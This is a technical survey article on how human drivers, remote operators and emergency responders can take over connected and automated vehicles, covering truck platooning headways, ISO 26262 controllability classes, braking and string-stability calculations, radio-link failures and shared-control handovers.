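# Human takeover and controllability of connected autonomous vehicles

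## What it means to control connected vehicles

A connected and automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey and that exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or computers elsewhere. The idea predates robotaxis. *Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Guanetti, Kim and Borrelli, 2018) describes how the California PATH programme, which began in 1986, demonstrated automated driving with four vehicles on a San Diego motorway in 1994. The attraction then was saving road space, because vehicles that exchange data about what they are doing can drive closer together. For lorries, closer driving also cuts air drag and fuel use.

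Connected autonomous vehicles still depend on people, whether a driver in the seat, an employee at a screen or a police officer who finds a car stopped across a junction. The question is whether any of them can still intervene usefully when the vehicles are linked.

When the driver of a single car takes over, this mostly affects the motion of that car. In a closely spaced string of lorries, a driver who brakes also forces the lorries behind to brake, and may have very little time to decide. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, warns that a following driver may be unable to avoid a collision if a malfunction hands back control just as the lead lorry brakes suddenly. In a robotaxi fleet, one fault can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and the number of operators on shift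 then matters more than the skill of any one operator.

### Takeover and the levels of automation

A takeover occurs when a human resumes control of a vehicle that was driving itself. The takeover request is the vehicle's signal for the human to do so. Researchers distinguish the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment the human must be in control, from the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Measured takeover times vary considerably with what the driver was doing beforehand, and the driver's first input may not be a good one.

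How much the human has to do depends on the level of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, three of which matter here.

- At Level 2 the vehicle steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout and must be ready to resume at once, with or without a warning. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane centring is an example.
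- At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. An example is a system that drives in a motorway traffic jam while the driver reads.
- At Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions and needs no human to rescue it there. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, work this way.

A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022) lists stopping on the hard shoulder, finding a parking place and making an emergency stop among the possible forms. The right one depends heavily on where the vehicle is, because a stop that suits a slow urban shuttle could be dangerous on a motorway.

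### Two kinds of link

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) consists of direct radio messages about position, speed, braking and intentions. Guanetti and colleagues put the useful rate at ten or more messages a second. V2V lets a vehicle use cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which allows shorter gaps because it uses these messages as well as the vehicle's own sensors to set the following distance. A string of vehicles following one another closely this way is called a platoon.

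Engineers usually give the gap between vehicles as a time headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. At 80 km/h, a headway of 1.5 seconds is a gap of about 33 metres, and a headway of 0.3 seconds is less than 7 metres. A platoon also needs string stability, meaning that a change in speed or gap shrinks as it passes back from vehicle to vehicle. Without it, light braking at the front can lead to an emergency stop at the rear.

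Platoons are an example of motion coupling, in which one vehicle's movement directly determines another's, as when one car tows another. Shared dependency is a looser link, in which many vehicles rely on the same software, map, mobile network or staff. Robotaxis in one fleet are linked in roughly this way. A failure in something they share can stop many of them at once, even though no vehicle's movement directly determines another's.

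The two links require different kinds of human help. A problem in a platoon spreads from truck to truck within seconds, so human reaction time matters a great deal. When a shared network has a problem, it can affect every vehicle at once and last for hours, so the number of people available to respond limits how many vehicles can get help.

It also matters where the decisions are made. *A Systematic Survey of Control Techniques and Applications in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes centralised control, in which one authority commands all the vehicles, from decentralised control, in which each vehicle decides using local information. It also describes mixtures of the two. A person who intervenes at a central authority can help every vehicle with one action, but a mistake there can also affect them all.

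### What is on the road in late 2026

Platooning has mostly been limited to trials. Polinori and colleagues counted about ten prototype systems for heavy vehicles over roughly a decade. The main European effort was ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project to make lorries of different brands platoon together. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the partners built their platooning function into seven demonstrator lorries from all the EU manufacturers and showed it on a public road in September 2021.

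ENSEMBLE's engineers specified two designs, which differ in whether drivers in the following trucks must be ready to take over. In the Platooning Support Function, each driver remains responsible for the driving, so the engineers kept the minimum headway at around 1.5 seconds to leave time to react. In the Platooning Autonomous Function, only the lead truck has a driver, and the headway can fall to 0.3 seconds. Pezzano and colleagues explain that the shorter gap is possible because nobody in the following trucks has to respond. The project never built this second version, partly because some of the technology it needs was not ready.

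Hauliers have more financial reason to buy platoons without drivers in the following trucks than platoons with a driver in every cab. The ENSEMBLE project's brochure, *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022), reports a direct business case for fleet owners only for the autonomous function, mainly because it saves on drivers. The support function, which keeps a driver in every cab, offers benefits to society, such as safety and road capacity, but at least 15% of trucks already drive within its following distance without any link.

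Meanwhile, much of the commercial effort has gone into trucks that drive themselves individually. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) describes automated trucks hauling freight for a customer. Another developer, Kodiak, plans to remove the safety observer from its Dallas–Houston run by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Such trucks could save on wages without having to follow another truck.

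V2V radio is more widely adopted than platooning, but the driving of a car that has it is not necessarily coupled to that of other vehicles. Cadillac and Audi had adopted it by 2018, and the SAE message standard at the time dealt mostly with awareness and safety warnings. Driving in formation needs more complex protocols, and Guanetti and colleagues found no established standard for these at the time.

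Shared dependency, by contrast, is already large and growing quickly. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The cars are also concentrated in a few places, so a local failure of power or mobile service could affect a large part of the fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Other companies, including China's Baidu, also run robotaxi services.

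Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. This matters for human control because when an empty car stops, nobody is aboard to describe the problem over the phone.

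Engineers have studied motion coupling for decades, but in 2026 an ordinary road user is more likely to encounter vehicles linked by shared dependency.

### The people who might intervene

The driver of a following vehicle has the role closest to ordinary takeover. Polinori and colleagues analysed two concept platoons with different levels of automation. In the two-truck Level 1 platoon, the following driver steers while the system controls speed. In the three-truck Level 2 platoon, the following drivers monitor the system and stand ready to take over, but do not steer or brake. At platooning distances, the trailer ahead fills most of the windscreen, so the two-truck concept includes a screen with live video from the front of the lead truck.

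Besides driving their own truck, the lead driver watches the platooning system, responds to its alerts and looks out for traffic that could threaten the trucks behind, which may carry different loads and brake differently. In the three-truck concept, the following trucks steer along the leader's path, so even a sensible swerve to avoid a hazard can endanger them. This risk still had one of the two highest ratings after the analysts applied their safety measures.

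A remote operator looks after vehicles from a control room, through either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator advises or authorises the vehicle, which continues to drive itself. For example, the operator might confirm that a lane is closed or approve a route around a parked van. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes the vehicle directly over a data link. A delay of a second or two in the link is tolerable when the operator is approving a route but dangerous when the operator is steering. Remote driving also occupies one operator per vehicle for as long as it lasts, whereas a remote assistant can move between vehicles, which the economics of a large fleet depend on. However, an assistant may not be able to keep up when many vehicles need help at once.

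Police officers and firefighters may need to move a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine, or stop one from entering a closed street, though they never chose a role in operating it. They receive no takeover request, and often they can control the vehicle only by phoning the operator. Their success then depends on whether the operator's staff answer, and the same staff also respond to calls from stranded vehicles.

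### Two meanings of controllability

In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. For a platoon of trucks, the state would be their positions and speeds, and the inputs would be the commands to their engines and brakes. This definition does not include human reaction time, so a platoon can be controllable in the mathematical sense even if none of its drivers could react in time to intervene.

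Vehicle safety engineers define controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures". The definition comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and NHTSA quotes it in a study of automatic lane centring. The persons involved include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. The standard has four classes of controllability. The percentages below come from Pezzano and colleagues, and the examples come from Polinori and colleagues.

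| Class | Description | Drivers able to avoid harm | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | Radio suddenly becomes louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | Steering column blocked when starting the vehicle |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | Anti-lock system fails during emergency braking |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | Brakes fail |

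Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injury and the frequency of the situation to obtain an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. This level, from A (least strict) to D (most strict), determines how rigorously they must guard against the failure, and it can rise when a human is less able to control the event. For a potentially fatal event in a situation that arises on almost every drive, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

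The controllability ratings in ENSEMBLE's safety analysis depend heavily on who is driving. For the support function, Pezzano and colleagues allowed the test driver 1.8 seconds to react and then calculated how hard the truck would have to brake. They rated an event C0 if the required braking was below 8 metres per second squared, which is full braking, and C3 if it was above. Only two of the 43 cases needed a safety integrity level, and both involved unintended braking that could cause a vehicle behind the platoon to run into it. But they assumed that the drivers were trained experts who would stay fully alert during a demonstration of about three hours. The result therefore supports that demonstration but provides little evidence about how a tired driver would cope at the end of a shift.

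The results for the autonomous function were very different. The analysts examined 208 cases and derived 16 safety goals, ten of them at level D. The increase is partly due to the wider scope, since these trucks also steer themselves. But the cab is also empty at a headway of 0.3 seconds, so there is no driver to react.

At higher levels of automation, the controllability classes no longer distinguish between hazards. NHTSA's analysts assigned an unexpected loss of lane centring safety integrity level B if a Level 2 driver was engaged and D if the driver was not, a case they included because drivers reportedly misuse such systems. For Levels 4 and 5 they assigned C3 in every case, since some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) places the change at Level 3, because the person in the seat may be unable to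 drive at all. That seems too sweeping for a Level 3 system that requires a capable driver to respond to a takeover request. For such a system, the chance of a successful takeover is worth measuring, and *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* offers a method by which trained raters judge takeovers.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the machine's own fallback in vehicles without a driver. It defines "transferability" as the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. It also compares the fallback that the designers claim with the one achievable in a given scene, where the hard shoulder may be blocked. The proposal fits a single vehicle well, but it could give good ratings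 to a hundred robotaxis that each stop safely in their lanes and together block ambulances from a city centre.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate whether a driver could, in principle, react in time. They can use traffic models to extend the calculation to the vehicles behind, but only as far as the models' assumptions about drivers hold. To learn what people actually do in that time, they need experiments, most of which use simulators and volunteers who know that no one can get hurt.

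Aviation and rail have decades of accident investigations and studies of professionals supervising automation. These include cases of what aviation researchers call automation surprise, when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Pilots have more training than motorists and usually more time to respond, so problems that pilots cannot handle should be taken seriously on the road. Trials of linked trucks use real vehicles in real traffic, but with selected drivers and few serious failures. The most direct evidence on shared dependency at full scale is the record of robotaxi incidents, including the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. Nobody designed those incidents as tests, and it is hard to tell from them how well the staff of a larger control room would have coped.

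## How much time close following leaves a driver

Suppose two trucks are travelling at the same speed, one close behind the other, and the leader brakes. Whether the follower hits the leader depends on the gap, the speed, how hard each truck brakes and how much later the follower starts braking. The time the follower has to start braking and still avoid a collision can be calculated with basic physics, and ranges from under half a second to several seconds.

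### When both trucks brake hard

Call the speed v, the gap d and the follower's delay T. Assume a straight road, and assume that both trucks brake at the same constant rate a until they stop. The leader travels v²/2a metres while stopping. The follower travels the same distance plus vT, which is how far it goes at full speed before its brakes act. The trucks therefore stay apart only if

vT ≤ d, or T ≤ d/v.

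The follower's delay must not exceed d/v, the time headway. The braking rate cancels out. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), a gap of 10 metres allows 0.45 seconds, 15 metres allows 0.68 seconds and 21 metres allows 0.95 seconds.

*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) proves that in worst-case braking the gap is smallest at either the start or the end of the manoeuvre, so comparing the stopping positions is enough.

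The delay T runs from the moment the leader starts to slow until the follower's brakes act. If a driver has to take over, T includes the time the system takes to detect the problem and issue a takeover request, the takeover time, and the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The takeover time alone averages two to three seconds in experiments on single cars, at least four times the delay that a 10-metre gap allows. For a delay of 2.5 seconds, the gap at 80 km/h would have to be 56 metres.

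The same rule is hard even for a machine to meet. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) examines the 2-metre gaps that some earlier studies had considered at motorway speeds. If the two vehicles have similar brakes, a 2-metre gap allows a total delay of 80 milliseconds at 90 km/h and 57 milliseconds at 126 km/h. The radio systems of the time could take 22 milliseconds in the worst case, and brakes could take up to 100 milliseconds to reach the commanded pressure. The paper calculates minimum safe gaps of 6.9 metres at 90 km/h and 9.7 metres at 126 km/h, both headways of about 0.28 seconds.

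Unequal brakes make matters worse. If the leader can brake at a rate b and the follower only at a lower rate c, the gap must also cover the difference between their stopping distances:

d ≥ vT + v²/2c − v²/2b.

If the lead truck brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower can manage only 6, the follower needs 10.3 metres more to stop from 80 km/h, so a 10-metre gap is too short even if the follower reacts instantly. One remedy is to put the truck with the weakest brakes at the front, so that every follower can stop at least as quickly as the truck ahead of it. But as *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* points out, the truck that is worst at stopping then has to deal with every emergency on the road ahead.

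### When the follower does not brake

Now suppose the follower's automation fails and the truck simply carries on at its original speed. While the leader slows at rate a, the gap shrinks by ½at² after t seconds. Contact comes when this equals d, so

t = √(2d/a).

This holds as long as the leader is still moving at contact, as it is in every case below. With a 10-metre gap, contact comes after 3.2 seconds if the leader brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, and after 1.8 seconds if it brakes at 6.

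These are times to collision, and a driver has to act earlier. How much earlier depends on how much harder the follower can brake than the leader. Suppose the leader slows gently at rate a, and the follower's driver responds after T seconds by braking at a higher rate c. The gap stops shrinking when the two speeds match, and the driver avoids contact if

T ≤ √(2d/a) × √(1 − a/c).

If the leader brakes at 2 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the second factor is 0.82. The table gives the results at 80 km/h. The first row corresponds roughly to the headway of ENSEMBLE's autonomous function, and the last row to that of its support function.

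| Gap | Longest delay, equal hard braking | Contact if the follower never brakes, leader at 2 m/s² | Contact if the follower never brakes, leader at 6 m/s² | Longest delay, leader at 2 and follower at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m | 0.30 s | 2.6 s | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| 10 m | 0.45 s | 3.2 s | 1.8 s | 2.6 s |
| 15 m | 0.68 s | 3.9 s | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 21 m | 0.95 s | 4.6 s | 2.6 s | 3.7 s |
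| 33 m | 1.5 s | 5.7 s | 3.3 s | 4.7 s |

An average driver following at 15 or 21 metres has a fair chance of avoiding a collision if the lead truck brakes gently, the takeover request comes at once and the driver then brakes firmly, but has no chance if the lead truck brakes hard. At a gap of 10 metres, with the lead truck braking at 6 metres per second squared, the trucks collide at a speed difference of 39 km/h, probably before the driver has touched the brake pedal.

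At a headway of 1.5 seconds, avoiding a collision depends on whether the driver is already paying attention. ENSEMBLE's analysts allowed their test drivers a reaction time of 1.8 seconds. With that delay, a follower 33 metres back would need to brake at about 7.2 metres per second squared to avoid hitting a leader braking at 6. That is just within the 8 they give for full braking. With a 2.5-second delay, the follower would need to brake at about 13, which a truck cannot do.

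### How a disturbance grows along a string

A third or tenth truck adds another requirement, string stability. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, derive it from a simple car-following model. Each vehicle tries to keep a fixed standstill distance plus a headway h multiplied by its own speed. The spacing error is the amount by which the actual gap departs from this target. The controller chooses an acceleration by adding up three terms:

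- kₐ times the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which arrives by radio
- kᵥ times the difference in speed between the two vehicles
- kₚ times the spacing error

The three k values, called gains, set how strongly the vehicle responds to each term. The vehicle carries out the resulting command after a delay τ, the time its engine or brakes need to act.

Engineers then treat any disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations and calculate what happens to each one. The transfer function H is the ratio of one vehicle's spacing error to that of the vehicle ahead. For this model it is

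H(s) = (kₐs² + kᵥs + kₚ) / (s²e^(τs) + (kᵥ + hkₚ)s + kₚ).

Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the ratio for an oscillation of angular frequency ω. The string is stable if |H(jω)| is at most 1 at every frequency. If the ratio were 1.1 at one frequency, an oscillation at that frequency would be 2.6 times as large after ten vehicles.

Delay limits how strongly a vehicle can safely respond, because a strong correction that arrives late adds to the disturbance. But if the response is too weak, the errors are not damped either. In the proof, the combined gain kᵥ + hkₚ therefore has both an upper and a lower limit. Ma and colleagues show that gains satisfying both limits exist if

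h > 2τ/(1 + kₐ).

A vehicle that relies on radar alone (kₐ = 0) needs a headway of more than 2τ, or 1.0 second when τ is 0.5 seconds. Also using the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, with kₐ at 0.5, reduces the minimum headway to 0.67 seconds. Using data from three vehicles ahead, with a gain of 0.2 for each, reduces it to 0.31 seconds. In simulations, spacing errors grew along the string when the headway was slightly below the minimum, at 0.9 seconds with radar alone and 0.6 seconds with one vehicle's acceleration.

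These headways are added to the standstill distance, which is 5 metres in the example. At 80 km/h the full gaps are about 27, 20 and 12 metres. Designers rarely know the exact delay τ, so *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018) requires stability for every value up to a known maximum.

Human drivers often fail this test by slowing down more than the car ahead. Guo, Orosz and Molnar (2022), in *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles*, simulated a lead vehicle followed by an automated car, five human-driven cars and another automated car. They gave each human-driven car a combined driver and vehicle delay of 0.8 seconds. Each human-driven car slowed more than the one ahead, and the last car slowed as much as the first even though the two automated cars drove more smoothly. When the automated cars exchanged their speeds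 by radio, the last car slowed much less. Putting the 0.8-second delay into the radar-only formula gives a headway of 1.6 seconds. This is only a rough guide because people do not drive according to the formula, but it suggests that a driver who takes over in a tight string should also drop back.

Another approach accepts that disturbances may grow along a platoon and limits the growth by capping the platoon's length. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) keeps the same gap at all speeds and uses data only from the vehicle directly ahead, a combination that may not be string stable. The vehicles therefore pass a count back along the string. A vehicle whose count exceeds the maximum length starts a new platoon by switching to a gap based on time headway.

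### Why intended acceleration is worth sending

Radar measures distance and relative speed, and both change slowly at first. If the leader starts braking at 2 metres per second squared, then after 0.3 seconds the speeds differ by only 0.6 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by 9 centimetres. The following vehicle needs time to distinguish these small changes from noise or from the leader easing off slightly. A radio message can report the deceleration directly.

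Sending the braking command before the lead truck's brakes act shortens T further. A follower that relies on sensors cannot respond until the leader's brakes have acted, and its own brakes then take time to act. If the leader transmits its command, the follower can brake at nearly the same time. With identical brakes, the two mechanical delays cancel and T shrinks to the time the message takes.

At 80 km/h, a sensor-only follower with a brake delay of 0.5 seconds needs a gap of at least 11 metres to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead when both brake equally hard. A connected follower that receives ten messages a second, with a transmission time of 22 milliseconds, waits at most about 0.12 seconds for a message and needs less than 3 metres. Real brakes differ, so engineers would have to add a margin.

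In simulations, automatic control can also handle gaps that are far too short for a human driver. *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) used a target gap of 5 metres, which is a headway of 0.23 seconds at 80 km/h. With the paper's method of timing the messages vehicles send, gaps stayed above 4 metres in a simulation of 120 vehicles and sometimes fell to about 3 metres with 480. The method also kept vehicles a safe distance apart when a follower braked to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared.

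### When the radio link fails

If the link fails while the leader holds its speed, the follower can keep its distance using radar, so losing the link does not by itself cause a collision. But the follower no longer knows the leader's acceleration, so kₐ drops to zero and the headway it needs rises from 2τ/(1 + kₐ) to 2τ. In the example from Ma and colleagues, the required headway rises from 0.67 seconds to 1.0 second, which is another 7.4 metres at 80 km/h. A truck that had used data from three vehicles would have to drop back 15 metres.

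A follower travelling 2 metres per second slower than the leader needs about 4 seconds to widen the gap by 7.4 metres and about 8 seconds to widen it by 15. During that time, it is driving without the data that made its gap safe. If the leader brakes hard, a follower 10 metres back that relies only on its own sensors, with a 0.5-second delay, would just fail to stop in time. At a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the speed difference on impact would be about 11 km/h, compared with 39 km/h if the follower did not brake. Even a weakened automatic system is therefore a much better first response than handing control to the driver.

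Losing only some messages can also be dangerous. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated ten vehicles at 108 km/h that lost messages while the leader was braking for a crash ahead. The vehicles tried to communicate ten times a second, and in one set of runs seven messages were lost after each one that arrived, leaving 0.8 seconds between updates. With some controller settings that were string stable when no messages were lost, the vehicles collided if the time gap was below a threshold between 0.68 and 0.75 seconds.

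When messages were lost at random, safety fell sharply once the loss rate passed 70%. At 80%, under one setting, most of 10,000 runs kept every gap above 8 metres, but a few ended in a collision. A few test drives could easily miss such a failure. The exact thresholds are specific to the model, which had fairly gentle braking and vehicles that were slow to respond.

String stability therefore does not guarantee that vehicles stay apart. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, external positivity, which in effect keeps the gap from falling below its standstill value while the follower adjusts to a new speed.

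When a communication link fails, cooperative systems usually reduce performance in stages. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018), a follower normally receives data from the two vehicles ahead. If one of them stops transmitting, the follower switches to a controller that uses the other vehicle's acceleration and the follower's own sensors. If both stop, it falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control. Ploeg and colleagues had proposed "degraded CACC" in 2015 as a transitional mode between full cooperation and sensors alone.

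Böhm and colleagues make the change gradual. Each vehicle monitors the communication delay and adds it to its own response delay. It first tries to keep its headway by changing how much weight it gives to data from each vehicle ahead. It lengthens the headway only if that is not enough, and then notifies the vehicles behind, which may also have to adjust.

They tested this with four one-tenth-scale model cars travelling at up to about 1 metre per second. The two rear cars aimed for a headway of 0.8 seconds. A first increase in delay had no visible effect on the spacing, because the cars could compensate by reweighting the data. After a second increase, the last car dropped back, then closed up again when the connection improved. The researchers proved that each car's controller remains stable as the delays vary, but they guarantee collision avoidance only once the gaps have settled. They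 leave collision avoidance while a gap is changing to future work, although that is also when a driver is most likely to receive a takeover request.

### When the radio gives an early warning

The same radio can also give a driver much more time. Guanetti and colleagues list warnings about forward collisions, roadworks and emergency vehicles among its uses, and messages can reach a vehicle before the hazard is in sight. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane D metres ahead. A truck that brakes at rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, so the driver can wait

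T = (D − v²/2a)/v

seconds before braking. At 80 km/h, a message from 300 metres away leaves 7.9 seconds if the truck then brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, and 11.6 seconds if it brakes at 6. From 500 metres, gentle braking leaves almost 17 seconds. A driver who first sees the obstacle at 100 metres has 2.6 seconds before having to brake at 6, and can no longer stop by braking gently.

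This advantage shrinks quickly at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Chen and Cetinkaya also simulated a crash site 380 metres ahead of the leader when it began to brake. With a deceleration setting of about 1.5 metres per second squared, the leader hit the site if it had been travelling above about 110 km/h. Stopping from that speed at that braking rate takes 310 metres, and at 110 km/h the leader covers the remaining 70 metres in only 2.3 seconds. An early message therefore gives plenty of time only if the truck also brakes firmly enough.

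A platoon still needs close automatic control when its drivers receive a warning. A driver 10 metres behind another truck needs nearly 12 seconds to widen the gap to 33 metres at a speed difference of 2 metres per second, which is longer than the 7.9 seconds available in the 300-metre example. It makes more sense for the automation to slow the whole string together while the drivers prepare to take over. The warning also depends on an equipped vehicle or roadside unit detecting the hazard. A truck has to rely on its own sensors to detect a car without a radio.

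### Which failures a driver could cover

A driver could take over in time after the link is lost if the leader holds a steady speed and the truck keeps following on its sensors until the driver has control. A driver could also respond to a hazard several hundred metres ahead if a radio warning arrives early enough. Some faults within the truck also develop slowly enough for the driver to respond. If a follower 10 metres back starts to accelerate by mistake at 1 metre per second squared, its driver can still avoid contact by starting to brake at 6 metres per second squared within 4.1 seconds.

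If automatic braking fails completely while the vehicle ahead slows gently, a driver following at 15 to 21 metres has 3.2 to 3.7 seconds. That is enough for an average takeover, but not if the driver is slow or the takeover request comes late.

No driver who first has to take over can respond in time when the leader brakes hard at platoon distances, whether or not the communication link has failed. The backup has to be automatic and already running when the leader brakes. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) proposes one that uses lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and runs in parallel with the main controller. The paper describes research on such fallback systems as limited, and notes that one group of earlier platoon controllers was designed for delayed messages but not for a complete loss of communication.

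## Models of how one driver's intervention affects other vehicles

A driver who takes over in time can still disrupt the traffic behind. Braking after a takeover forces the vehicle behind to slow, and its driver may respond by taking over as well. At roadworks, a stream of automated vehicles may hand back control within seconds of each other. Researchers have modelled these effects, mostly in simulation, basing driver behaviour partly on measurements and partly on assumptions.

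### Sharing control during a platoon takeover

Drivers in a platoon sometimes need to take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, argue that a driver who suddenly gets control half a second behind another vehicle will feel too close and brake hard, without considering the vehicles behind. Their controller therefore keeps the automation involved during the handover. The driver's pedals and the automation each request an acceleration, and the vehicle carries out a weighted average:

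a = α × a(human) + (1 − α) × a(machine).

The weight α is the human's share of control, not the fraction of time the human drives or the fraction of vehicles with human drivers. If the driver's braking input is 6 metres per second squared and the automation's is 1, the vehicle brakes at 2.5 when α is 0.3.

The automation also plans for the driver's likely response. The paper treats the handover as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first knowing how the other will react. It assumes the driver wants a longer gap with little pedal effort and sees only the current gap and speeds. The automation tries to match the speed of the vehicle ahead and receives that vehicle's planned movements by radio.

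In computer simulations, a CACC platoon followed a human-driven vehicle whose speed rose and fell in a regular wave. The variations in the gaps shrank from vehicle to vehicle when the human share of control was 0 or 20%, but grew when it was 40% or more. The platoon was string stable only when the human share was below 32.7%. When the vehicle in front braked hard, the gaps stayed safe with a human share below 40%, but some vehicles collided when humans had most of the control.

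The paper also reports that its controller reduces the effect on traffic behind by up to 60%. A disturbance lasted 100 seconds under full human control and 40 seconds under full machine control, so the 60% is the difference between a complete takeover and no takeover. A shared handover falls somewhere in between.

Real drivers do seem to brake harder when the gap is short. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, fitted a braking law to 822 takeovers on real roads. If v is the driver's speed, c the speed at which the gap is closing and s the gap, all in metres and seconds, then

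braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × c / s^1.22.

For a driver travelling at 80 km/h and closing at 2 m/s, this gives braking of 0.9 m/s² at a gap of 33 metres and 3.8 m/s² at 10 metres. The 10-metre figure is an extrapolation, because the drivers were not in platoons, but it fits the assumption that a takeover at platoon distance produces sharp braking.

The 32.7% limit is more doubtful. It depends on a modelled driver who always makes the best choice for a fixed set of preferences, and no real person tested the controller. The limit also creates a safety problem when the driver sees a hazard that the automation has missed. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared while the automation requests no braking, a 30% share for the driver slows the vehicle at only 2.4, and it needs 103 metres to stop from 80 km/h instead of 31. A practical system would need a way to give the driver full braking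 immediately.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the driver's share of control below 30% until the gap to the vehicle ahead is large enough. If the car drops back gently from 10 metres to 33, the driver would stay below that limit for nearly 12 seconds while taking over.

### Takeovers that nobody requested

Many drivers take over without a takeover request because they dislike how the car is driving. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, studied these interventions with 48 people in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove manually behind another car on a two-lane road with roadworks, then experienced an aggressive and a conservative style of automation. They could switch the automation on and off with a button and earned a bonus for arriving within three minutes without speeding or crashing.

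The researchers counted 34 takeovers in 48 automated drives, 19 with the conservative style and 15 with the aggressive one, and analysed 29 of them. In the examples they show, the car slowed sharply when the driver took over and fell behind where the automation would have put it. The effect was greatest when the driver took over while the car was speeding up again after a slowdown, and many of the takeovers happened at about that point.

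To explain the timing, the researchers used a model in which distrust builds up until the driver acts:

E(now) = E(a moment ago) + d × U + random noise.

E is the accumulated evidence against the automation, and d is how quickly the driver accumulates it. U measures how far the automation's gap and speed differ from those the driver would have chosen, and how late the car is running. The driver takes over when E passes a personal threshold. A small difference in driving style can therefore lead to a takeover if it lasts long enough.

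The researchers then simulated five human-driven cars behind the participant's car. They measured each car's disturbance by squaring the difference between its speed and the original steady speed of 26.2 metres per second (94 km/h), adding up the squares over time and taking the square root. This measure, called the L2 norm, gives extra weight to large drops in speed. A car that travels 10 metres per second below the steady speed for two seconds scores 14, while one that travels 5 metres per second below it for four seconds scores 10, although both fall behind by the same distance.

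The team ran the simulation 3,000 times with and without the takeovers, varying how the following drivers behaved. On average, a takeover substantially increased the disturbance of the participant's own car, and the disturbance then grew much faster through the five cars behind. Part of that growth occurs because the simulated human drivers in those cars tend to amplify any slowdown.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a controller to drive more like a human while smoothing traffic. In 2,000 simulated runs, it reduced takeovers by over 12% compared with the simulator's original automation, and by 30% compared with a controller fitted to real automated cars. When drivers did take over, speed changed more smoothly.

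Data from real roads support the idea that drivers take over when the car drives differently from how they would. Wang and Zhou compared the speed at which cars with Level 2 automation closed on the vehicle ahead with the speed predicted by their model of human braking. The more a car's closing speed exceeded the prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second.

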